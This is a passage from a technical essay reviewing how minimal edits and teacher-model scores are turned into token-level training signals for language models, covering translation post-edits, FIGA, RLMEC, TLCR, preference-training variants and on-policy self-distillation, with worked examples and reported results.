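If a minimal edit measured how wrong a translation was, worse translations would need more changes. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues could check this because their dataset has post-edits and separate quality ratings from 0 to 100. They measured editing as the number of edits divided by the length of the translation.

In one English sentence, a man wakes up in a cage and enjoys rubbing its rusted bars. In the Chinese translation, he rubs a rusted pub. Raters gave the translation a low score of 33, but the edit rate was only 0.33 because replacing "pub" with "metal bar" repairs the meaning. The editor also replaced the verb for "rub" with a synonym and the Western full stop with a Chinese one. An exact comparison marks all three changes the same way.

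The opposite case is a sentence about two fighters who battle to a standstill and knock each other out. Raters gave its literal Chinese translation a score of 73. The editor made it more fluent without changing the meaning, and the edit rate was 1.00, as high as if every word had been wrong.

Such mismatches are common. The correlation between rating and edit rate, which would be −1 if they agreed perfectly, was −0.76 for Romanian to English but only −0.42 for English to German, −0.21 for English to Chinese and −0.14 for English to Japanese. These figures suggest that the number of marked words is a poor measure of how bad an answer's errors are. They don't test whether the marks are in the right place, because they concern whole sentences.

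Kanojia and colleagues found the same disagreement in newer data. Their test set has 1,149 translations from four language pairs. Each translation's rating was in the bottom 30% for its language pair, but editors had changed it much less than usual. Some weren't bad in absolute terms, because the bottom 30% for English to Tamil includes ratings up to about 82.

### Current practice in translation

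One response is to correct the tags automatically. Yang and colleagues replaced each BAD phrase with the corresponding phrase from the corrected version and measured how much this changed the sentence's predictability to a language model. If the difference was small, they assumed the meaning had hardly changed and set the tag back to OK. They trained first on the corrected tags, then on the translators' marks. The final correlation with those marks rose from 0.25 to 0.28 for German and from 0.39 to 0.40 for Chinese.

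The method assumes that a change of meaning makes a sentence noticeably more or less predictable. That assumption would be risky in mathematics. A simple language model probably assigns about the same probability to "Answer: 24" and "Answer: 40", so the method could leave a wrong number unmarked, as it does harmless synonyms.

People can instead mark errors directly. WMT's word-level contest began using such labels for several language pairs in 2022, with annotators also classifying each error. But this is slow, and the Eval4NLP organisers cite annotator agreement of only 0.25 to 0.34 for an earlier study that used the same detailed scheme.

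Post-editing tags remain in use because they are easy to produce. Kanojia and colleagues, whose collection appeared in August 2026, provide word tags for 79,301 translations. They generated the tags for 40,685 of these by applying the old rule to existing post-edits. To check their program, they also regenerated tags that earlier datasets had published, and got a Matthews correlation of 0.963 with the originals. This confirms that they applied the rule correctly, but it also means that the tags contain almost nothing beyond the two texts, so they can't add evidence about why the translator made a change. Tools can also show translators word-level predictions as highlights, which Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tried with 42 professional post-editors in *QE4PE*.

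### Keeping the edits that several corrections share

If unnecessary edits are mostly matters of taste, different corrections should disagree about them and agree about real errors. Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGEC*, use this idea to correct the grammar of Chinese sentences. Their system starts with a first attempt at a correction. A critic model then writes several critiques of that attempt, and a second model revises the attempt once for each critique. A program compares every revision with the attempt and lists the edits character by character. With $N$ revisions, the system keeps an edit $e$ only if

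$$n(e) > N/2,$$

where $n(e)$ is the number of revisions that contain it. Two edits count as the same only if they are of the same type, in the same position and with the same content.

Qwen3-8B was the revising model in the test below. Precision is the share of its edits that match a reference edit, and recall is the share of the reference edits that it made. The combined score gives more weight to precision.

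| Critiques | Votes needed | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.6% | 42.2% | 46.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 55.2% | 36.7% | 50.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 53.4% | 41.8% | 50.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 54.8% | 40.0% | 51.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 53.8% | 42.5% | 51.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 52.7% | 40.8% | 49.8 |

Voting removes a fair number of bad edits and loses few good ones, and most of the gain comes from the second critique. With six critiques, requiring more votes generally raised precision and lowered recall, and a threshold near half worked best. The benefit was smaller for a version of the model already trained on grammar correction, where four critiques raised precision from 57.0% to 59.7% and lowered recall from 46.1% to 45.5%. Voting also takes more computation. With four critiques, the model without that training and the critic together wrote an average of 294 tokens per sentence, compared with 45 for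 the model alone.

Even with voting, nearly half of the untrained model's edits did not match a reference. Some of these may be acceptable corrections that the references don't include. Chang and colleagues describe a sentence with a missing component that either "a foundation for" or "a safeguard for" could fill. When the critic reviewed its own results over several rounds, it kept generating edits that replaced one phrase with the other.

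A disagreement like this would also make a vote fail. If two of four revisions inserted "a foundation for" and the other two "a safeguard for", neither phrase would get the three votes it needs. The system would leave the sentence incomplete, although all four revisions added text at the same gap. For a blame map, it would be better to count votes for each position, whatever the replacement.

Agreement between critiques is also weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. In CriticGEC, all the critiques come from the same model, so most of them can repeat a mistake that the model makes habitually. The comparison program can also produce false agreement. If ten critiques correct "very very good" to "very good", either "very" could be the deleted word, but the program makes the same choice each time because it compares the same two texts. One "very" therefore gets all ten votes and the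 other gets none.

Using different critics would reduce the shared habits, but it wouldn't separate an error from its consequences. Any competent critic that makes the consistent repair of the tank answer with as few changes as possible will make the same five edits, so the vote would be unanimous for both the wrong sign and its four consequences.

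## How marked words become training signals

To train a student on a blame map, researchers have to turn each mark into a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers a token's probability. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 did this with marks from minimal edits. Newer methods have largely replaced these three, though some still use parts of them. The experiments from the three earlier methods remain useful because they partly separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the corrected text.

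### FIGA and its fixed weights

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced FIGA, the earliest of the three, in *Beyond Imitation*. They collected questions that Alpaca-7B, a small open model, had answered badly, along with a much better reference answer to each. GPT-3.5 named the main fault in the bad answer, such as inaccuracy or missing detail, and then used the reference to correct the answer. The researchers prompted it to keep the edit distance as low as possible. The 17,333 corrections took an average of 39 edits each, about half the 76 needed to turn the bad answer into the reference. That is still a lot of editing, given that GPT-3.5's output averaged 143 tokens.

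FIGA compares the two texts by edit distance and trains the student to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} w^{+}_t \log \pi(\tilde{y}_t) + \sum_{t} w^{-}_t \log \pi(\hat{y}_t),$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the correction, $\hat{y}$ is the student's answer, and $\pi$ is the student's probability for a token given the question and the tokens before it. The weight $w^{+}$ is 1 for tokens that the critic inserted or substituted, and $w^{-}$ is 0.5 for tokens that it deleted or replaced. All unchanged tokens have weight 0. Training therefore makes the critic's new words more probable and the student's replaced words less so.

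In the consistent repair of the tank answer, all five changes get the same weights, but their effects differ. A model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. A training step changes a token's raw score roughly in proportion to $w(1 - p)$, where $w$ is the token's weight and $p$ is its current probability. Suppose, as before, that the student writes the plus sign in six attempts out of eight, and that it assigns 99% probability to each number that follows from whichever sign it has written.

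| Token | Student's probability | Weight | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus sign in the student's answer | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Each wrong number after it | 0.99 | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Minus sign in the correction | 0.25 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Each right number after it | 0.99 | +1 | +0.01 |

The student learns mostly from the minus sign, even though the blame map doesn't distinguish the sign from its consequences. The student can already compute 8 − 2 = 6, so it has little to learn from the 6 once the minus sign is in place.

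The same arithmetic makes the one-token edit harmful. The student would almost never write "Answer: 40" after "240 / 10 = 24", so the push on the 40 is close to +1, the largest in either example. This trains the student to state a number that contradicts its own working.

### When penalties do harm

Training can also keep reducing the loss by making a penalised token ever less probable, because the logarithm has no lower limit. The penalty has its strongest effect on tokens that the student was already unlikely to write. Guo and colleagues mention that training on bad examples is unstable in practice, and they add a filter so that FIGA penalises a marked token only if the student gave it a probability above about 55% (a negative log-probability below 0.6).

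The filter has an odd effect on carried-over errors. If the student wrote the plus sign in only half its attempts, the filter would exempt the sign and keep the penalties on the four numbers that followed from it, though those penalties would be weak.

The results below are averages over seven tests of knowledge, bias and general helpfulness.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 31.7 |
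| Full FIGA | 34.9 |
| No penalties | 34.2 |
| Penalties only on marked tokens that the filter would exempt | 29.3 |
| Penalties on every marked token | 28.1 |

Penalizing every word the critic removed left the model worse than it was before training. With the filter, the penalties raised the average score by 0.7 points. The gain came from TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model scored 42.0 on it with penalties and 37.0 without. The other six tests together showed no net change.

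In the corrected text, giving weight only to the words marked by edit distance worked better than two alternatives that Guo and colleagues tried. When they also gave unchanged tokens a weight of 0.3, the average fell from 34.9 to 33.0. With no penalties, asking ChatGPT which words of the correction mattered gave 31.4 or 31.6, depending on how they used its ratings, compared with 34.2 for edit distance. So comparing the texts seems to be a good way to choose which words to teach, but it doesn't show that the replaced words caused the failure.

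### RLMEC trains its own critic

FIGA trains a model on corrections that GPT-3.5 wrote in advance. RLMEC, by Chen and colleagues, trains a small critic that can score and correct the model's new answers during training.

The critic learns to find the first wrong step in an answer and to rewrite the answer correctly with minimal changes. For the first task, a program splits the wrong answer into sentences, and the critic is given the reference solution and identifies the first wrong sentence. The prompt includes a warning that the answer may use a different method from the reference and still be correct.

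Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, generated examples of both skills from a few written by people. The small critic then learned to imitate these examples, a process called distillation. On question-answering tasks, the critic's rewrites were about as accurate as Claude 2's and slightly closer to the student's text.

In the paper's formulas, the critic receives the first wrong step before it rewrites the answer. But the published rewriting prompt has no field for that step, and the reward formula doesn't include it. So practice at finding errors probably helps only by making the critic better at rewriting.

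### From a probability to a penalty

To score a student's answer, the critic doesn't have to write a correction. It receives the question, the reference solution and the answer, and treats the student's tokens up to some point as the beginning of its own correction. Its probability $P$ for the student's next token then shows how likely it would be to keep that token. The reward is

$$R = \text{clip}(P - 0.5,\; a,\; b),$$

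where the clip replaces any value below $a$ with $a$ and any value above $b$ with $b$. For wrong answers, Chen and colleagues set $a = -0.1$ and $b = 0$, so the student can only lose. For right answers they set $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, so it can only gain.

| Critic's probability | $P - 0.5$ | Reward in a wrong answer | Reward in a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.48 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
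| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.70 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0.98 | +0.48 | 0 | +0.48 |

In a wrong answer, every token with a probability below 0.4 gets the full penalty of −0.1. The critic might give the plus sign in the tank answer a probability of 0.02 because the sign is wrong, and the word "Time" a probability of 0.3 because "Duration" or "Filling time" would work just as well. The student can therefore get the same penalty for a replaceable word as for a false one.

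Only a few tokens change in the critic's training examples, so it learns to copy the student's word in nearly every place where that word is sound. "Time" should therefore usually score close to 1, however many synonyms it has. If so, the clip is fairly harmless, and it also stops a few extreme scores from dominating the training.

I would expect the reply to hold for most words, but its strength depends on how well the critic has learned to copy.

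Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the rewrites and their edit distance, but not how often a correct word scored below 0.5. One of their results is weak evidence that phrasing affects the scores. A 7-billion-parameter student did slightly better with a critic of its own size than with a 13-billion-parameter critic, averaging 62.1% against 61.3% on question answering and 38.2% against 37.5% on mathematics. These differences are under one percentage point, but if the scores depended only on finding errors, the larger critic should have done at least as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that a critic built from the same model as the student has a similar distribution, meaning that it tends to choose the same words.

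It is harder to predict whether a carried-over error will be penalized. When the critic reaches the 10 in the tank answer, the preceding text is "8 + 2 =", which still has the wrong sign. If the critic continues that text, it predicts 10, and the student's token gets no penalty. If it follows the reference solution, it predicts 6, and the 10 gets −0.1. The critic's training offers little evidence of which it will do, because the corrections it learned to write would already have had a minus sign at that point.

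### Learning from the corrected text

RLMEC feeds these rewards into Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the student. The rewards are only half of the method. The critic also writes out a correction of each wrong answer, and the student learns to produce that correction from the question alone. In this imitation loss, each token of the correction has the weight

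$$w_j = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if the critic inserted or substituted token } j \\ \phi\gamma & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\phi$ reduces the weight of unchanged tokens. The blame map therefore enters the training twice, once through the critic's probabilities and once through edit distance.

Through imitation, the student can also learn things that can't be shown by marking its text, such as the missing conversion to seconds. The correction includes the added tokens, so the student trains on them with the higher weight.

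### The number series

Chen and colleagues illustrate their rewards with a multiple-choice question that asks for the missing number in the series 1.25, 7.5, __, 270, 1620. The choices are (A) 50, (B) 65, (C) 45, (D) 55 and (E) 40. The student wrote that each number in this simple multiplication series was 6 times the previous one, and answered B. The right answer is C, since 7.5 × 6 = 45. Chen and colleagues consider the reasoning correct and only the final answer wrong, and RLMEC penalizes the letter B.

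Everything before the letter is true, so B is the first wrong token in the text, and changing it to C is the smallest possible edit. But the student never wrote down the product, so it had to multiply 7.5 by 6 and match the result to a letter while producing a single token. It may have multiplied wrongly, picked the wrong letter or guessed, and we can't tell which from the text. Writing "7.5 × 6 = 45" first might well have prevented the failure, in which case the error came from skipping that step, even though the edit marks the letter.

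RLMEC is unlikely to teach that step. The reference solution also goes straight from the ratio to the answer letter, so the critic has no product to copy, and adding one would make the edit larger. The student learns to prefer C to B on this question, which won't help it with another series.

In a second, more successful example, a waiter has 12 customers, 15 leave and 14 arrive. Before training, the student wrote 12 − 15 = 3 and then 14 + 3 = 17. After RLMEC, it added the arrivals first to get 26, then subtracted 15 to get 11. A minimal edit of the old answer would have changed the 3 to −3 and the final result to 11. The trained student avoided the negative number, so it seems to have learned something more general than a replacement for the marked token, though one example is weak evidence.

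### How much the marks contribute

Chen and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter student with parts of RLMEC removed. The table shows the student's accuracy on common-sense questions (ECQA), school science (ARC), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and the mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
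| Before RLMEC | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Without token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Imitation only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

Dropping token-level supervision makes little difference. Accuracy falls by 0.68 points on ECQA, about 15 of its 2,194 questions, and rises by 0.23 points on GSM8K, or 3 of its 1,319 questions. The token-level version scores higher on three of the four tests, so it may help a little, but differences this small could be due to chance.

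Dropping imitation sharply lowers mathematics performance. The GSM8K score falls from 58.15 to 7.35, and all four scores end up below where the student started. Chen and colleagues explain that a student with only token-level rewards has to find the correct behaviour in a very large space of possible answers. That would explain why it failed to improve, but not why it lost an ability it already had. The penalties may have caused this loss, because a penalty makes one token less probable without indicating what should replace it, so the student may shift to something worse. FIGA's unfiltered penalties also left a model worse than before.

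The corrected text may not be worth 50 points on GSM8K, because imitation also keeps the student close to sensible writing, and training on the student's own earlier correct answers might have prevented the collapse just as well. The "imitation only" row is a fairer guide to the text's value. Imitation alone retains 51% to 68% of the improvement on three of the tests and beats the full method on GSM8K. The marks may have contributed to these results too, because Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the changed tokens kept their extra weight.

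In a separate comparison, the student trained on its own correct answers and the critic's rewrites, without penalties or token weights. This gave 41% of RLMEC's average improvement on question answering and 59% on mathematics. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the figures were 61% and 91%.

On mathematics, most of the gain seems to come from the corrected text rather than the marks. On question answering, the split is less clear. The tank calculation suggests why the marks might add so little. Ordinary imitation of the consistent repair already puts most of the training signal on the minus sign, because that is the one token to which the student gives a low probability. A more decisive test would place the same number of penalties on randomly chosen tokens. If that worked as well as RLMEC, the location of the marks would hardly matter.

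### TLCR and graded rewards

*TLCR* (Token-Level Continuous Reward, 2024), by researchers at the Korean university KAIST and elsewhere, uses minimal edits without having the student imitate the corrections. It starts with pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. GPT-4 sees both answers and edits the rejected one as little as possible to bring it into line with human preferences. Tokens that it deletes or replaces get the label "negative", tokens that it adds or substitutes get "positive", and the rest get "neutral".

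A second model, the discriminator, then learns to predict these labels from the question and the text so far. Its target is 0 for a negative token, 0.5 for a neutral one and 1 for a positive one. During the student's training, its output $D$ becomes the reward

$$r_t = 2D_t - 1,$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The discriminator needs neither a correction nor a reference solution at this stage, so it can score any new answer.

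This method penalizes replaceable words less than RLMEC does. The discriminator's loss is lowest when it predicts the average of the targets it has seen in similar places. If GPT-4 always replaced a certain kind of word, the average is 0 and the reward is −1. If it replaced the word in three cases out of ten and kept it in the rest, the average is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the reward is −0.3. But averaging, like voting among critiques, doesn't separate an error from its consequences.

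The main test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.90 |
| One reward per answer, GPT-4's edited pairs | 4.21 |
| FIGA | 4.35 |
| One reward per answer, original pairs | 4.68 |
| Token rewards fixed at −1, 0 or +1 | 4.89 |
| TLCR | 5.04 |

Graded rewards beat fixed ones by 0.15. On another set of questions, GPT-4 preferred TLCR's answers to the fixed version's 61% of the time.

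The most relevant comparison for the blame map is between two students trained with rewards from the same edited answers. The student given a single reward per answer scored 4.21, and the one given rewards for tokens scored 4.89. Neither imitated the corrections, so the location of the changes seems to have helped by itself. However, the gap probably overstates the benefit, because whole-answer rewards worked better with the original pairs than with the edited ones. Fixed token rewards beat that stronger version by only 0.21.

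*TLCR* also shows that token rewards can work without imitation, at least for general conversation. It attributes RLMEC's heavy reliance on imitation to an inadequate reward model. TLCR instead restrains the student with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. It also needs both positive and negative rewards. The student's answers grew longer without negative rewards, because extra tokens could earn more positive reward, and shorter without positive rewards, because fewer tokens meant fewer penalties.

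The discriminator predicted GPT-4's labels with 81.4% accuracy. *TLCR* presents this as agreement with human preferences, but the labels came from GPT-4's edits, so the figure measures only how well the discriminator predicts those edits. In one published example, the discriminator marks the spelling "samoosa" as bad and "samosa" as good. "Samoosa" is a normal spelling in South Africa, so the discriminator seems to have penalized another word that was replaceable rather than wrong.

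### What remains in use

Zhang's survey of credit assignment covers papers from January 2024 to July 2026 but lists neither RLMEC nor TLCR (FIGA predates that period). Their absence is only weak evidence that the field has moved on, because Zhang warns that the search may have missed papers. The survey does list Intervention Training, in which a model proposes corrections to its own steps.

Edit-based weights survive in preference training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common method that trains on pairs of answers and widens the margin

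$$M = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}_t)} - \sum_{t} w_t \log \frac{\pi(y^{-}_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}_t)},$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer, $y^{-}$ the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the student. In standard DPO, every $w_t$ is 1. A minimal edit then helps even without marks, because the tokens before the first change are the same in both answers and cancel out. For the tank answer and its consistent repair, training would begin at the sign. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) creates such pairs by rewriting the losing answer only at its dispreferred tokens, with the winning answer as a guide.

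*TD-DPO* (2026) adds marks to this scheme to make a model less sycophantic in conversations about autism therapy. It sets $w_t$ above 1 for the changed tokens of the rejected answer and below 1 for the shared ones. *GAW-PO* (2026) also weights the rejected tokens, but calculates the weights from the model's gradients instead of from edits. It reduces a penalty where it estimates the penalty would interfere with preferred behaviour, and never raises one above the standard level. This addresses the kind of damage that FIGA's unfiltered penalties may have caused.

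*Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026) closely follows RLMEC's way of scoring and works on problems with diagrams. Its teacher receives a reference solution and an instruction to make the smallest possible edits, then scores the student's existing tokens without writing a correction. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) also takes token scores from a model that revises answers, but needs only a right-or-wrong verdict on the first attempt. Both use informed teachers, which score a student's tokens with information the student didn't have.

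Some recent work still trains models to imitate the corrected words. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (November 2026) trains a model to write an editor's replacement at the point where its answer failed. It doesn't penalise the original words, and leaves to future work a comparison with a version that does.

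## Scoring the original words without writing a correction

A critic that writes out a correction has to make the whole text consistent, which is why the repair of the tank answer changes four numbers as well as the sign. Methods that became popular in 2025 and 2026 skip the correction. A second model, the teacher, reads the student's answer from the beginning and computes the probability it would have given each token. If the teacher gives a token a much lower probability than the student did, training makes the student less likely to write that token.

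The teacher may be a stronger model that has seen only the question, or an informed teacher, often a copy of the student, that has also seen feedback or a solution. The two can score the same answer quite differently.

### The score

Let $x$ be the question, $y_t$ the token being scored and $y_{<t}$ the student's own text up to that point. The score is

$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

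where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and $f$ is the feedback or solution. A teacher that has seen only the question has no $f$. A score of 0 means that both models found the token equally likely. At −1, the teacher found it about 2.7 times less likely than the student did, and at −5 about 150 times less likely.

RLMEC did not use the student's probability for a token, so a replaceable word like "Time" got the full penalty in a wrong answer if the critic gave it a probability of 0.3. If the student also gave it 0.3, the log-ratio is log(0.3/0.3), which is 0. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a teacher that tends to write "Duration" would still penalise "Time".

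Thinking Machines use this score as each token's advantage in on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own answers. The method takes little compute because the teacher processes the student's answer in one pass instead of generating its own, and it can score partial answers as well as complete ones.

In Thinking Machines' main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions to 400,000 problems scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from a trend, Thinking Machines estimate that reaching 70% by imitating more worked solutions would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. They were trying to reproduce a result from the Qwen team at Alibaba, which had reported 74.4% from distillation after 1,800 hours of processor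 time, compared with 67.6% from reinforcement learning on outcomes after 17,920 hours.

So the scores are an efficient way to make a student resemble a better model, but that doesn't show that they work by locating errors, since a student could gain from copying a good teacher at almost any point in an answer. In a control experiment in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the scores of only about 1% of its tokens, chosen at random. Its average on three competitions rose from 37.2% to 38.6%, compared with 39.2% when it trained on the scores of all its tokens. The difference is too small to rank the two versions, and each chosen token kept its own score. But the student evidently didn't need the teacher's score for any particular token.

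### The tank answer, scored

The teacher scores each token given the student's preceding words, so once those words lead to a wrong number, the teacher assigns that number a high probability. That is why the teacher in the ice-cube example from Thinking Machines didn't penalise the final answer.

The table applies this to the tank answer, using invented probabilities. The teacher is a strong model given only the question.

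| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score | Changed in the consistent repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.75 | 0.02 | −3.62 | Yes |
| 10, after "8 + 2 =" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | Yes |
| Time | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.46 | No |
| 10, after "240 /" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | Yes |
| 24, after "240 / 10 =" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | Yes |
| 24, after "Answer:" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | Yes |

The edit-based map gives five equal marks, while the scores assign nearly nine tenths of the total penalty to the sign and the rest to "Time", a word no critic would change. "Time" gets a small penalty because, after a false net rate, a good teacher would sometimes write "Wait" there instead. The student could still have corrected its answer at that point, but an edit can't mark a missed chance to do so.

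Scoring the original words also makes omissions easier to locate. In the answer that lacked the conversion to seconds, comparing the texts marked only a correctly copied 40. A teacher that assigns high probability to "40 × 60" after "240 / 6 = 40" would assign low probability to "Answer", so the penalty would fall where the student left out the step.

This method assumes that the teacher can detect the mistake. If the teacher would also wrongly add the leak three times out of four, the plus sign scores 0 and the map marks no error.

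An informed teacher also gets conflicting evidence at the end of the answer, because the working leads to 24 but the solution it was shown gives 40. If it assigns the final 24 a probability of 0.30, that token scores −1.19, and the map marks the wrong final answer as well as the error that caused it. The clean result in the ice-cube example may therefore depend on the teacher not having seen a solution.

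### A student as its own teacher

Stronger teachers aren't always available, especially for the strongest models. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the student as its own teacher. The model gets the question again, along with any error message its program produced and a correct solution if one of its other attempts succeeded, and is prompted to solve the question correctly. It then rescores its original attempt as if it were writing that attempt now.

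In the tank problem, the two attempts that subtracted the leak could serve as solutions for the six that added it. SDPO therefore doesn't need an outside solution, as long as the student sometimes succeeds or the environment returns feedback more informative than "wrong".

SDPO also scores tokens that the student could have written but didn't. At the sign in the tank answer, an informed teacher might raise the probability of a minus from 0.25 to 0.98, a score of +1.37. This teaches the student what to write, which RLMEC's penalties did not, as well as what to avoid. To save memory, the method compares only the student's most likely tokens at each position, for example the top 100.

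In one small example, the question asked for a Python function returning all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model rescored its answer, it gave low scores to only a few tokens, at the place that needed to change, without seeing a corrected function. But the function was a correct answer to the original question. The low scores marked a conflict with the feedback, which is an error only if the feedback is sound.

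On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only outside feedback was whether an answer was right or wrong, two models averaged about 70% with SDPO and 67% with GRPO. But after five hours of training, GRPO was ahead by about three points in biology for both models, and by a similar margin in tool use for one of them.

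Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains in larger models. They suggest that a model needs to be good at using information in its prompt before it can teach itself. This is plausible, because if a model can't connect an error message to a line of its program, the message won't help it identify which tokens are likely to be wrong.

### What the scores add up to

The informed teacher's score has a second interpretation, which Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, derive from Bayes' rule. The joint probability of the next token and the feedback can take two forms, depending on which comes first:

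$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, f)\, P(f \mid x, y_{<t}) = P(f \mid x, y_{\le t})\, \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Rearranging gives

$$s_t = \log \frac{P(f \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(f \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Each token's score is therefore the amount by which the token makes the feedback more or less predictable. When the scores are added up, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_t s_t = \log \frac{P(f \mid x, y)}{P(f \mid x)}.$$

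The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the feedback, which measures how much more probable the feedback is once the answer is known. The result requires the model's predictions with and without feedback to be consistent with a single probability distribution. Training doesn't guarantee this consistency, so Shen and colleagues treat the result as an interpretation. The result is also exact only if the teacher and the student are the same model, whereas SDPO's teacher is usually a lagging copy of the student.

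If the feedback is only that the answer is right, the score is the change in the log-probability of success. Continuation tests estimate something closely related by letting the model finish an answer many times. This score seems to be what a blame map should contain, although the logarithm has an odd effect. Suppose the student's chance of success on the tank problem changes as follows while it writes a wrong answer.

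| After the student writes | Chance of a right answer | Change in percentage points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net rate: 8 | 26% | – | – |
| + | 2% | −24 | −2.56 |
| Time | 0.5% | −1.5 | −1.39 |
| The final 24 | 0.01% | −0.49 | −3.91 |

The plus sign is the source of the error and removes nearly all of the student's chance of a correct answer. An informed teacher that used its information perfectly would still penalise the final 24 most, because that number removes almost all of the chance that was left. Real teachers only approximate this, and one that follows the student's working closely will penalise the 24 less.

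The interpretation also fits poorly when the feedback is an error message. Taken literally, the formula would reward the token that caused the error, since that token makes the message more likely. SDPO's teacher is supposed to penalize that token, because its prompt asks for a correct solution. The $P$ in the formula is then a quantity implied by the model's predictions, not a forecast of which message will appear.

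### Credit for stock phrases

An answer can make the feedback more predictable without containing any good reasoning. Shen and colleagues show this with a programming problem about binary strings. The raw scores were high almost everywhere, including on the word `import` and on the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently". A teacher given a correct program may assign such wording a high probability whatever the question was.

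They test for this by swapping in another question. The teacher keeps the same answer and the same feedback but sees an unrelated problem $x'$ from the training batch. If it still finds a token likely, the token has little to do with the original question. Their method, CREDIT, subtracts part of this generic expectation from the score:

$$R_t = s_t - \lambda \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x', f, y_{<t}).$$

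In the tank answer, "Answer:" would probably stay likely after the question was swapped, while "240 /" would make little sense if the new question never mentioned 240 litres. In the binary-string example, the words "swap" and "contiguous", which belong to the problem, had high specific credit. "Median", part of a wrong choice of algorithm, stood out as a mistake.

The table shows average accuracy across four sciences and tool use.

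| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 30.4% |
| GRPO | 58.4% | 54.6% |
| SDPO | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CREDIT | 67.0% | 68.2% |

More than half of CREDIT's gain over SDPO for OLMo comes from biology, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.1%, with a margin of error of more than 11 points on each figure. On LiveCodeBench, CREDIT scored 49.8% and SDPO 48.1%. These gains are modest, but using one swapped question per answer lengthened each training step by only about 1%.

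The best results came from subtracting only 5% to 10% of the generic term, and larger shares made the student steadily worse. If the only problem were stock phrases getting too much credit, subtracting more should have helped. This may be because the swap is a crude test. Feedback about binary strings attached to a question about something else is a strange prompt, and a teacher's predictions after it may mean little. The subtraction also rewards any token that is unlikely after the wrong question, whether or not it is a good choice after the right one.

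### When the teacher has no need to check

A more serious problem appears in thinking models, which write long reasoning before they answer. They try out cases, check their steps and go back when something looks wrong. An informed teacher already has the conclusion the reasoning should reach.

Kaur and colleagues trained five such models on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each model's teacher was a copy of that model given the full reference solution. They tested the trained models on 90 problems from three competitions, with 16 attempts per problem and up to 38,912 tokens per attempt.

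| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

All five got worse. Three training runs per model gave the same direction every time, though OLMo's decline is small enough to be chance.

The 4,096-token limit on training answers is unlikely to explain the decline on its own, though it may have made the models forget how to reason at length. Under the same limit, the smallest model improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when a larger, 8-billion-parameter teacher saw only the question, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher also saw the solution. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full working.

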